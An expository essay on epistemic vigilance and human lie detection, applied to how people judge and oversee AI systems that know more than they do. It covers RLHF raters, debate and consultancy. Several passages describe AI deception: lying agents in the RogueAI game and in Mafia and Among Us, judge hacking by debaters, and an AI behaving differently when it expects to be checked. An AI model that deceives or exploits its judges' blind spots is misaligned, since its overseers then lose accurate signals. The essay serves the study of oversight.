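# Human epistemic vigilance and the judging of AI systems that know more than the judge

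## Epistemic vigilance and the human judge of AI

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes by which people assess whether to believe what others tell them. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard account, which draws on philosophy, linguistics and psychology and concerns people listening to other people. AI systems now answer questions, write programs and argue for conclusions, sometimes on subjects where they are right more often than the reader. Their developers ask people to rate the answers and train the systems on the ratings. How well this works depends on whether the signs people use to tell good testimony from bad still indicate truth when a machine produces the testimony.

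### Why listeners filter what they hear

Sperber and colleagues begin by distinguishing what listeners and speakers want from a conversation. A listener gains from hearing things that are true and relevant. A speaker gains when the listener comes to think or do what the speaker intended, and a falsehood sometimes achieves this better than the truth. Other people are mistaken about as often as oneself and know things one does not, so a listener who blindly trusted everyone's competence might still benefit overall. Lies are more dangerous than honest ignorance because the liar chooses them for their effect. If lying always worked, people would no longer benefit from listening and would stop, leaving speakers with nobody to influence.

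People nevertheless talk constantly, often with others whose interests differ from their own. Sperber and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners calibrate their trust well enough to keep communication worthwhile for both sides. On their account, vigilance also makes speakers more honest, because they have fewer chances to gain by lying.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian disputes this in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013). He agrees that human testimony is reliable but attributes this mostly to the honesty of speakers, citing research on deception detection and animal signalling. If Sperber and colleagues are right, people bring a working filter to a conversation with an AI, and the open question is how badly the AI disrupts it. If Michaelian is right, people never filtered very much, and whether they can rely on what an AI tells them depends almost entirely on whether it is honest.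 Evolutionary argument alone seems unlikely to settle the disagreement, since vigilance could be one of the reasons speakers are honest. Experiments on what listeners detect are better evidence.

Vigilance is compatible with a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd. People walk without fear of collision, but they loosely watch where others are heading and pay more attention when somebody lurches. Psychologists dispute whether people are vigilant in this way or accept whatever they hear and examine it only afterwards.

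Checking also takes effort. Nobody can compare each new claim with everything they know, or work out afresh how far to trust each speaker on each topic, so people fall back on general impressions of a person, which they form very quickly. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, viewers judged the trustworthiness of a face after a tenth of a second, and their judgements correlated at 0.73 with those that viewers gave with no time limit. The correlation measures how stable the impression is, not whether it is right. People also spend little effort on claims that make no difference to them, such as a radio comment about a sport they do not follow. When they do check a claim, they mostly use the few beliefs they already needed to understand it. Such checking relies on whatever signs are easy to read, so it works only as long as those signs accompany true claims.

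### Checking the speaker and checking the message

A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning she has the information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both vary with the topic and the occasion. A dealer who knows Japanese prints thoroughly may still be a poor guide to the one she is selling. Source monitoring means assessing a speaker's competence, honesty and motives, and keeping track of who said what.

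Memory researchers use the same term more narrowly, for the processes by which people work out where a memory came from. People can judge a speaker well without source memory, which is remembering where a piece of information came from. Mahr, Mascaro and colleagues describe an example in *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* (2021). In earlier experiments by Whitcombe and Robinson, young children had to say which of two toys was in a tunnel. When the toys differed in colour and a child had only felt the hidden one, the child tended to defer to an adult who had seen it. Many children correctly decided whether to defer even though they could not accurately report how they had formed their own belief.

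Source memory matters when a source turns out to be bad and people want to discard what they took from it. Working with AI seems to weaken it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up ideas and write a sentence about each, with or without a chatbot, and asked them a week later where each idea and sentence had come from. When the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95% lower than when the person had done both. These people may have judged the chatbot's ideas well at the time, but they would have had trouble telling which ones to revisit if the chatbot proved unreliable.

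Listeners can also examine the message itself. In plausibility checking, they compare a claim with what they already believe, and the more the two conflict, the more likely they are to reject the claim. Suppose you believe Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You also know that medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor, and you will give up whichever belief you hold less firmly. In coherence checking, listeners look for contradictions within a message and for gaps between its reasons and its conclusion. Sperber and colleagues use "coherence checking" for the Gil case too, but the distinction matters because someone who knows nothing about a subject can still notice when a speaker contradicts herself.

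*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* defends leaning towards one's own prior beliefs when evaluating testimony, though this would be a bad general rule for learning. Other people sometimes have an interest in misleading us, a risk that doesn't arise with what we see for ourselves. But this leaning also makes surprising truths harder to accept. Mercier, Majima and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, name two ways in which people come to accept such truths. A listener may trust the source enough to override the conflict, or the speaker may offer an argument. A good argument requires little trust, because the listener can see that it would be incoherent to accept the premises and reject the conclusion. Arguments are therefore an attractive way for an AI system to justify an answer to somebody who has no reason to take its word, although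 most practical arguments still contain premises that the listener has to take on trust.

### Where AI development relies on human judges

People can often recognise a helpful or honest answer even though nobody can write down a formula for one, and developers use that ability to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement". Developers can have another AI model do the rating, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between human labels, which are expensive, and machine labels, which can be brittle or open to exploitation. The *International AI Safety Report*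 (2025) adds that lapses in human attention and comprehension limit the quality of the resulting systems. Mistakes also matter more in training than in conversation, because raters who regularly fall for smooth answers teach the model to produce more of them, whereas a reader who falls for one ends up with a single false belief.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge supervise an AI system whose work the judge cannot fully check alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two slightly different definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on how to align a model when people have time for only a limited amount of oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) were concerned with human ability, and with how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More raters would help with a shortage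 of time but might do nothing for a shortage of ability. *Comprehension Audits* also notes that no leading AI company has been documented using such methods in production, so the evidence about them comes almost entirely from experiments.

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which two copies of the same model debated a little-known technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge read the exchange before choosing. The method rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the judge only has to recognise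 the flaw in a bad argument, because the opponent has a strong incentive to point it out. Sperber and colleagues describe a similar division of labour among people, in which each side looks for reasons in its own favour and scrutinises the other side's. This works well provided that everyone wants the right answer, a condition that AI debaters aiming to win do not meet. A debater can also succeed by judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

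The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one expert or AI argues for a single answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the consultant had the wrong answer half of the time and the judge could ask questions for as long as seemed useful. They meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, since in both a non-expert faces one expert who can't simply be trusted. It is harsher than RLHF in that a real model may be right far more than half of the time. For that reason, Zachary Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline to beat in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Still, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

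Discussions of oversight often call the AI "superhuman", which for a judge need only mean better than that judge at the task in question. AI already is in some fields. Somebody without mathematical training who has to grade an AI-written proof, for example, is already judging a system that is better at the task. On other tasks the same system may be no better than its judge. Shi and colleagues gave people and AI models 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Committees of three people got 62.5% right and the model Sonnet got 65.3%, but only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model on 15.5%. The model's advantage was large on questions of bias and fairness, while the people caught a relatively large share of its errors on questions about deceptive AI behaviour.

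Experimenters who study oversight have to create a gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, and they do it in two main ways. Some use information asymmetry, letting the debaters read material hidden from the judge. Others, including Carro and colleagues, have a strong model argue before judges who are not experts in the subject. Hiding a text creates a clean gap in what the judge has read, but this is a different problem from being unable to follow the reasoning.

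### How much a cue is worth

To say whether a cue survives the move from human speakers to machines, one needs a measure of what it was worth to begin with. Cue validity is how much a cue changes the odds that a statement is true. The likelihood ratio measures it: how often the cue appears with wrong statements, divided by how often it appears with right ones. Multiplying the earlier odds of error by this ratio gives the new odds:

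$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{right})}$$

A ratio above 1 makes error more likely and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. A ratio of exactly 1 means that the cue is worthless, however striking it may be. (Turning the fractions over gives the odds that the statement is true.)

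Suppose a human speaker is wrong half of the time, and hesitates in 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In 200 answers, the speaker hesitates over 40 of the 100 wrong ones and 10 of the 100 right ones, so 80% of the hesitant answers are wrong. Of the 150 fluent answers, 60 are wrong, or 40%. The likelihood ratio for a wrong answer is 4 when the speaker hesitates and two thirds when the speaker doesn't. Fluency here is mild evidence of truth, and a listener who uses it does better than one who ignores it.

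Now suppose that an AI system is also wrong half of the time, but hesitates equally often whether it is right or wrong. Both ratios are then 1, so hesitant and fluent answers each have a 50% chance of being wrong. A judge who keeps the human ratios will put the chance of error in a fluent answer at 40%, and will make this mistake on nearly all of the system's answers if it almost never hesitates. The mistake grows when the judge relies on several such signs. Suppose the judge also counts confident wording and orderly structure, gives each of the three signs a ratio of two thirds, and treats them as independent. The judge then puts the chance of error at about 23%, when it is still 50%. This can happen without anyone lying to the judge, whose reasoning is sound for the human speakers it was learned from.

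### Three ways a check can fail to transfer

Some cues are missing when people judge an AI. AI-written text comes with no face or tone of voice, and a chatbot has no stake comparable to the reputation a person may lose by misleading a colleague. Losing these cues would do little harm if judges noticed the loss and returned to their prior estimate. But according to Sperber and colleagues, people look for reasons to doubt and accept what they have understood when they find none. On this account, the absence of warning signs counts in the speaker's favour even when none could have appeared.

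In other cases the cue is present but takes the AI no effort to produce. A person who explains a technical subject fluently and in good order has usually had to work to learn it, so their fluency is informative. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, hypothesises that chatbots get past vigilance largely for this reason, but this has not yet been tested directly. A cue that takes no effort can still be informative. Stating a confidence level takes a model no effort, yet Shi and colleagues found that the stated confidence of the two models they tested carried some information. When a right and a wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance. So a judge has to ask how closely the cue is related to truth in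 the particular system, because the effort needed to produce it does not settle this.

Finally, a cue may still be valid when the judge cannot assess it. A gap in a proof is one of the best signs of error, but only for someone who can follow the proof. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises this as a limit on debate too, since a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's ability to reason through. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the problem measurable by separating how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

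The same arithmetic shows how much the second kind of error can weaken a check. Suppose a check, done properly, flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A flag then multiplies the odds of error by 18, which raises a 50% chance of error to 95%. A judge who does the check properly half of the time and otherwise flips a coin will flag 70% of wrong answers and 27.5% of right ones. A flag now multiplies the odds by only about 2.5, which raises the same 50% chance to 72%. Since the check itself has not changed, this judge needs help carrying it out, which debate is supposed to provide, whereas a judge misled by fluency needs to stop counting fluency as evidence.

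That second judge may well learn to discount fluency. Vigilance is partly learned, so it is reasonable to expect people to retrain it. Maynard gives the example of advertising, which people came to discount over the twentieth century as they grew used to it. If readers of AI text come to treat fluency as no evidence either way (a ratio of 1), the illusion in the example disappears, but they are back at 50% and still can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. To do better they have to find cues that are valid for AI, and learning those takes more than exposure. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people learn to check an assistant's answers, excludes practice without correct feedback, because people cannot then learn whether a verdict was right. It also requires that the learner know enough to make the check at all. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but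 a judge whose AI system is better than anyone available at the task may never find out which of its answers were wrong.

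## Experiments on detecting lies between people

Psychologists have measured how well people detect lies since at least 1941. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of these experiments, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 others. Most of the judges had a short message from a stranger and no way to check it, which is roughly the position of someone reading a chatbot's answer.

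### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, 41 people each judge 16 statements, one from each of 16 strangers. Half of the statements are lies. For example, a speaker might misstate an opinion or give a false account of an event they saw. The statements last about a minute, and the judges usually watch them on video with sound. Most judges are students, and few have anything to gain from being right.

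On average the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing what they heard. Accuracy varied little between experiments, with a standard deviation that Bond and DePaulo put at 4.5 percentage points after allowing for chance, and no group of judges averaged more than 73%. They note that an effect of this size is respectable by the standards of social psychology, but it is little help in deciding about a single statement. Judges said "lie" to 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths, so a verdict of "lie" multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by only about 1.2.

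Seeing the speaker's face barely helped judges detect lies. Judges were right 50.5% of the time when they watched silent video, 53% when they only heard the speaker, and 54% when they saw and heard the speaker. People who read a transcript did about as well as those who saw and heard the speaker, though fewer experiments tested this. Not having a face to look at is therefore less of a disadvantage for someone reading an AI's text than one might expect.

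In experiments that varied whether speakers could prepare, judges found planned lies slightly harder to tell from truths, and planned statements seemed slightly more honest. Comparisons between experiments gave mixed results. A language model can produce a polished account of anything on request, so in effect all its lies are planned. This probably makes only a small difference to judges whose accuracy is already close to chance.

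### Believing by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks the tendency to believe others is sensible. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners believe them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, listeners don't even consider that they might be hearing a lie. This is a stronger claim than that of Sperber and colleagues, who think listeners are always loosely vigilant.

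The standard experiment cannot measure how well people detect lies unprompted, because asking them whether a statement is a lie makes them think about lying. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine proposes that without such a prompt people catch almost no lies as they hear them. If so, the 54% accuracy figure overstates how well people detect lies in ordinary conversation, and presumably also when they ask a chatbot a question without considering that it might deceive them.

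Since judges do better on truths than on lies, their overall accuracy depends on how many of each they get. Hee Sun Park and Levine expressed this in a simple formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = p_{\text{truth}} \times a_{\text{truth}} + p_{\text{lie}} \times a_{\text{lie}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of truths or lies among the statements and $a$ is the judges' accuracy on each kind. With equal shares, the average figures give 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%. Overall accuracy rises to 59.6% if only a tenth of the statements are lies and falls to 48.4% if nine tenths are, even though the judges' ability to tell lies from truths stays the same. Somebody who believed everything would score 90% when a tenth of the statements were lies, without catching any of them.

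*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) tested the formula in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest statements, both for people in the conversation and for people watching it.

Suppose a mostly honest AI system makes 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, and people judge it as they judge each other. They will correctly identify 47 of the lies but also mistake 351 of the 900 truthful statements for lies. Only 12% of their accusations will be correct, and 9% of the statements they believe will be lies. A developer who reported only the judges' overall accuracy of 60% would hide both figures.

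Urging judges to be more suspicious would not help much. In the experiments Bond and DePaulo reviewed, groups that caught more lies also disbelieved more truths, and the differences between groups came largely from how suspicious they were rather than how well they could tell lies from truths. Greater suspicion mostly means missing fewer lies but disbelieving more truths, which is worthwhile when lies are common or very harmful.

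Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, attributes the consistent, slightly above-chance accuracy to a few transparent liars who usually give themselves away, while most people lie well. The numbers fit this explanation. If judges guessed "true" 61% of the time regardless of what they heard, but one liar in eight was obvious, they would catch about 47% of the lies. If this explanation is right, the human average is a poor guide to how well people would detect lies from a particular AI system, because everyone who uses a given model is judging the same speaker, which may be a transparent liar or a very good one.

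### Wrong cues or weak cues

People could be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) summarises a 2003 meta-analysis in which Bella DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 cues from 120 studies. Most cues had little or no connection with lying, including looking away and fidgeting, which many people believe are signs of it. Liars had slightly higher voices and wider pupils. They also spoke for less time, gave fewer details and told somewhat less plausible and less logical stories.

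Even the better cues were weak. The correlation between lying and the number of details was −0.20. If the number of details follows a bell curve, about 58% of lies and 42% of truths fall in the less detailed half, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

Hartwig and Bond then asked how much of the judges' failure was their own fault. They used the lens model, which treats a person's verdict and the truth as two things that one can predict from the same cues. It splits the correlation between actual and perceived lying into three factors:

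$$0.21 = 0.36 \times 0.63 \times 0.93$$

The first factor, 0.36, is how well the measured cues predict whether someone is lying. The second is how well they predict the judges' verdicts, and the third is how closely the two sets of predictions agree. A judge who used the cues perfectly would therefore improve only from 0.21 to 0.36. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, the cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of 0.80.

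People mostly use the right cues to detect lies, without knowing it, but the cues are poor. In 51 of 58 countries, people asked how to spot a liar most often mentioned the eyes, yet eye contact had little to do with their actual verdicts. They tended to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Training in the correct cues may have achieved so little because people already use them. In one experiment, even training in cues that have nothing to do with lying slightly improved performance.

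The figure of 0.93 is less certain than the others. Hartwig and Bond could not calculate it from individual studies, so they got it by division, and other reasonable assumptions would put it between 0.73 and 0.86. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, objects more generally that cues come in bundles, such as a confident or friendly manner, and that analysing them as if they were independent can give spurious results. Many people's manner also doesn't match their honesty. An honest autistic person, for example, may seem deceptive. Neither objection implies that the cues are stronger signs of lying.

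People judging AI-written text can't observe a voice or pupils, but this is a small loss. The bigger problem is that they react strongly to apparent incompetence and ambivalence, and a fluent language model can be wrong without showing either.

### Why rehearsed stories stay consistent

Both the public and professionals expect liars to contradict themselves, according to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*. Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall tested this by interviewing people up to three times over about eleven days. Liars were as consistent as honest people, or more so. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual explanation. A liar knows that contradictions look bad and tries to repeat the earlier story, while an honest person tries to remember the event again each time. Because memory is partly reconstruction, the honest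 person's account changes a little.

When a person's account of an event changes, the accuracy of the changed details depends on the kind of change. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled the same event twice. Details that appeared in both accounts were correct 95% of the time. Details that people left out the second time were correct 93% of the time, and details that they added were correct 87% of the time. Only contradictions were unreliable, at 49%, and there were few of them. An interviewer who distrusts every addition or omission will therefore mostly be distrusting true details.

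A chatbot is well suited to the liar's strategy of staying consistent, because the input for each reply normally includes the earlier conversation, while a human liar must rely on a fading memory. Consistency within one conversation is therefore very weak evidence of honesty. The interviewer could ask the model the same question in a fresh conversation, much as the police question accomplices separately. But a model may well repeat the same falsehood each time, and its honest answers may also vary in wording and detail.

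### What works better

Outside the laboratory, people seldom detect a lie by watching the speaker. Levine writes that they find out later, from a confession or from evidence that the statement was false.

Investigators who already have evidence can use it more effectively by withholding it at first, a method called the strategic use of evidence. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* gives the example of a suspect whom cameras recorded in a shopping mall where a robbery took place. The interviewer asks where the suspect was without mentioning the recording. Innocent people tend to say they were in the mall, while guilty people tend to leave it out. A guilty suspect who then begins to sense that there is evidence may change his story and admit to having been in the mall but not in the shop. *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that the method works best when the interviewer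 reveals the evidence in steps, from a vague hint to a precise time and place.

*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* calls this by far the most promising method that relies on human skill, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and expertise and suits investigations of one or a few suspects. The evidence for it comes from eight studies, which typically used mock crimes. The method doesn't depend on the speaker having a face or getting tired, so it could work on an AI agent. Someone with a log of the agent's actions could ask the agent for an account of them before showing it the log. This requires that the questioner have some evidence and that the agent not know what it is. A judge may have no such evidence when the AI knows more about the whole subject.

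Interviewers can also create differences between liars and truth-tellers by asking questions that the liar did not prepare for. Masip and colleagues had some participants carry out innocent tasks and others commit a mock crime. Everyone then had to claim to have done the innocent tasks, but the guilty could first ask the experimenter anything about those tasks. An interviewer then asked about specific details, some irrelevant to the story, such as the colour of an office door, and demanded quick answers. A week later the interviewer asked the same questions again without warning.

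Consistency between the two interviews correctly classified about 70% of the participants, evasive answers such as "I don't remember" 85%, and the accuracy of the answers over 90%. The interviewers' verdicts were right only 54% of the time, so they missed most of the information in the answers. However, scoring accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, such as the colour of a door, so the best of these measures also relies on outside evidence.

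Hurrying a language model or waiting a week will not make it forget, and it can invent a door colour as easily as report one. Unexpected questions are still useful when the judge can check the answers, but otherwise questioning may do harm. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who hear a speaker being questioned believe the speaker more but judge no more accurately, and strategic questions are needed to improve accuracy. This is a reason to be cautious about letting judges cross-examine AI debaters.

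Knowing the speaker's motives should also help, if Levine is right that people lie when they have a reason to. Suppose, using invented figures, that one statement in ten is a lie in general, but one in two when the speaker has a strong reason to lie. Learning of the reason then multiplies the odds of a lie by nine, whereas a judge's impression multiplies them by only 1.2. Listeners can often guess a person's motive, such as that of a dealer selling a print, but an AI system's aims come from its training and from instructions that the user usually cannot see. For example, the company that runs a chatbot may have told it to favour a product. The user would learn more from reading those instructions than from studying the chatbot's manner.

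### When the liar is a language model

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that ran for three days at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two agents, both running on OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, about an incident such as a stolen password. One agent was told to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Both were told that the one found guilty would be permanently shut off, so they had the same motive to be believed. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which to shut off.

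In 415 completed games the players chose correctly 56.6% of the time. This is above the 50% expected from guessing, but not by much. It also looks slightly better than the human baseline of 54%, but picking the liar out of a pair is an easier task than judging one statement at a time. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, truths seemed more honest than lies by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a judge with that ability would pick the liar out of a pair with probability

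$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.24}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.57$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The players thus did about as well against GPT-4.1 as people do against each other, although they could ask questions and most judges in the older experiments could only watch.

The judges did not use all the information available to them. The lying agent hedged in 30% of its answers and the honest one in 17%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The lying agent also asked three times as many questions back. A simple statistical classifier using hedges, question marks, ellipses and word counts found the liar in 75.6% of games. Picking the agent that used fewer words would have found the liar in 60.8%.

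The players concentrated on content. In about two thirds of the games, they asked both agents much the same questions, which made no significant difference. Players who made a direct accusation did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average.

This differs from Hartwig and Bond's finding that human liars gave weak cues, which judges used fairly well. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that text classifiers sometimes beat people at detecting human liars, but seldom by a wide margin. Here the classifier led by 19 points, though it had learned from hundreds of games with known answers, while a player saw at most eight replies and learned the truth only at the end. Training people in the right cues, which has largely failed for human liars, might therefore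 help them detect this particular model's lies.

Whether AI systems are better liars than people is harder to say. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people. In each game, a secret minority of two players tried to avoid exposure. A detector named at least one of the two in 52% of the AI transcripts and 59% of the human ones, and Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI agents deceive better. But the detector was itself a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, so the result is little evidence about human judges. Messages were also much longer in the AI games, averaging 110 words compared with 6 in the human games.

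The evasiveness of the lying agent in *RogueAI* seems to extend beyond that game. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analysed 1,100 simulated rounds of Among Us, another game with hidden impostors, and found that AI agents deceived mainly by being vague and seldom by stating falsehoods. For now, a judge may have some reason to distrust an AI that answers a question with a question. But a developer could probably remove the habit with an added instruction or further training, and a judge who had learned to treat evasiveness as a sign of lying would then take a direct answer as a sign of honesty.

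## How children and adults choose whom to believe

People who cannot detect a lie from the way someone talks may still know whether the speaker has been right before or what she stands to gain. Psychologists have studied how children use such knowledge, mostly in experiments where two speakers disagree and the child has to side with one.

### Preferring the speaker who was right before

*Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) reported the experiment that set the pattern for later studies. Three- and four-year-olds watched one person name objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. The children could then learn the names of unfamiliar objects from either person. Those who could consistently say which person had been reliable or unreliable went on to trust the reliable one, while the rest chose indiscriminately.

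Real speakers are seldom always right or always wrong, so Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) varied the number of mistakes in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*. Forty-one children watched films in which two women named four familiar objects, sometimes wrongly, such as by calling a brush a plate. In one film, one woman named all four correctly and the other named none correctly. In another the scores were three and none, and in another four and one. The women then gave different made-up names, such as "toma" and "gobi", to objects like a rubber squeegee, so the children could choose between them only by their earlier accuracy.

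The different scores show which rule a child is using. A child who trusts anyone who has ever been right cannot choose between a woman with four correct answers and a woman with one. A child who distrusts anyone who has ever been wrong cannot choose between a woman with three correct answers and a woman with none. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in every comparison. Three-year-olds did so only when she had made no mistakes, and a second experiment, with scores of three and one, gave the same result. Three-year-olds seem to stop trusting a speaker after a single error, while four-year-olds seem to keep a rough count.

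The exact age at which children begin to favour more accurate informants is uncertain. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combined four studies with 374 children and found no sign that four-year-olds could identify the relatively more accurate of two informants. Seven-year-olds identified the better informant 88% of the time and chose to ask that informant 80% of the time, but accepted the informant's answer only 59% of the time, so recognising the better source and believing it are evidently different skills. The general tendency to favour accurate informants is well supported, though. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn from Others*, reviewed 63 papers with 6,525 participants and found selective word learning even in the youngest samples.

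Children are swayed by more than accuracy. From about age four, they also favour informants who are older, stronger, more familiar or nicer, according to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*. Physical strength presumably has little to do with whether someone knows what an object is called.

### What a track record says about an AI system

*The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* points out that relying on past accuracy requires both a track record and independent knowledge. The children in these experiments had this knowledge, since they already knew what a brush was, but someone judging an AI system that knows more than they do can check only some of its answers.

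Without feedback, a judge may mark the AI's answers by whether they match the judge's own opinions. Suppose the judge is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the questions. A friend who shares all the judge's misconceptions will agree with the judge on every question but be right on only 70%. A judge who marks by agreement will therefore think the friend much more reliable than the AI.

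The judge could avoid this by counting only answers that somebody can check. If the AI gets 100 such answers right in a row, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 3%, since a system with a 3% error rate would do this less than 5% of the time. But the result doesn't measure the AI's accuracy on other kinds of question, including those that nobody can check, where the judge most needs help.

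We judge what other people can do by assuming that abilities go together. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can almost certainly add fractions. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people make such inferences about language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 judgements, across 79 kinds of task, of how a right or wrong answer to one question changed people's expectations about another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes mattered a great deal, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes led people to rely on them for questions they got wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they may still make them where people don't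 expect them.

Failures can also mislead a judge. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, cite earlier research in which people lost more trust in a machine than in a person after each failed at a task that looked easy. A person who fails at an easy task is probably bad at hard ones. A language model may still be good at them, so a judge could be wrong to dismiss it for such a failure.

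An AI system may also behave differently when it can tell that somebody will check its answers, just as a swindler may promptly repay several small loans to get a large one. Testers cannot rule this out from a record of only checked answers, so they would have to mix in questions that look uncheckable but whose answers they know.

Testers can build a much longer track record for an AI system than anyone could for a human acquaintance, because they can pool thousands of answers from the same version. That record is less useful for judging a new version, which may have different strengths.

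### Reading the speaker's motives

An accurate speaker can still mislead on purpose. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, describe three studies of how children aged three to five deal with this. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred information from a benevolent person to information from a malevolent one. In the second, the children heard that a speaker was a liar, and only from the age of four did they understand that what the liar said was false. In the third, they heard that the speaker intended to deceive them. Children began to recognise lies from this description at around four and kept improving through the fifth and sixth years of life. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that these three abilities are separate and develop at different times.

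Younger children can be very trusting. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a game by Couillard and Woodward in which a sticker lay under one of two bowls and an adult always pointed to the empty one. The experimenter called this adult "tricky", and the adult would keep the sticker if the child lost. Three-year-olds saw where the sticker was after each round, but after ten rounds they still had not learned to choose the bowl the adult had not pointed to.

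Mascaro and Morin think that children under four have most of the abilities they need to be vigilant but seldom expect deception. They doubt the explanations that three-year-olds lack the self-control to resist a confident adult or cannot yet think about false statements and beliefs. They note that three-year-olds reject a claim that contradicts what they can see, and say false things themselves to hide a misdeed or be polite. *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting* (Mascaro, Morin and Sperber, 2017) attributes this expectation of honesty to a trusting stance that supports communication. The stance resembles the default that Levine describes in adults.

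Adults can do more with a motive once they know it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a model by Kerem Oktar and colleagues of how a rational listener should treat advice. The listener assumes that the speaker chooses words for their effect on what the listener will do, and that the speaker values each possible action $a$ at

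$$R_{\text{joint}}(a)=\lambda R_L(a)+(1-\lambda)R_S(a)$$

where $R_L$ is the listener's gain from the action, $R_S$ is the speaker's gain, and $\lambda$ measures benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener then works backwards from the advice to what the speaker probably knows.

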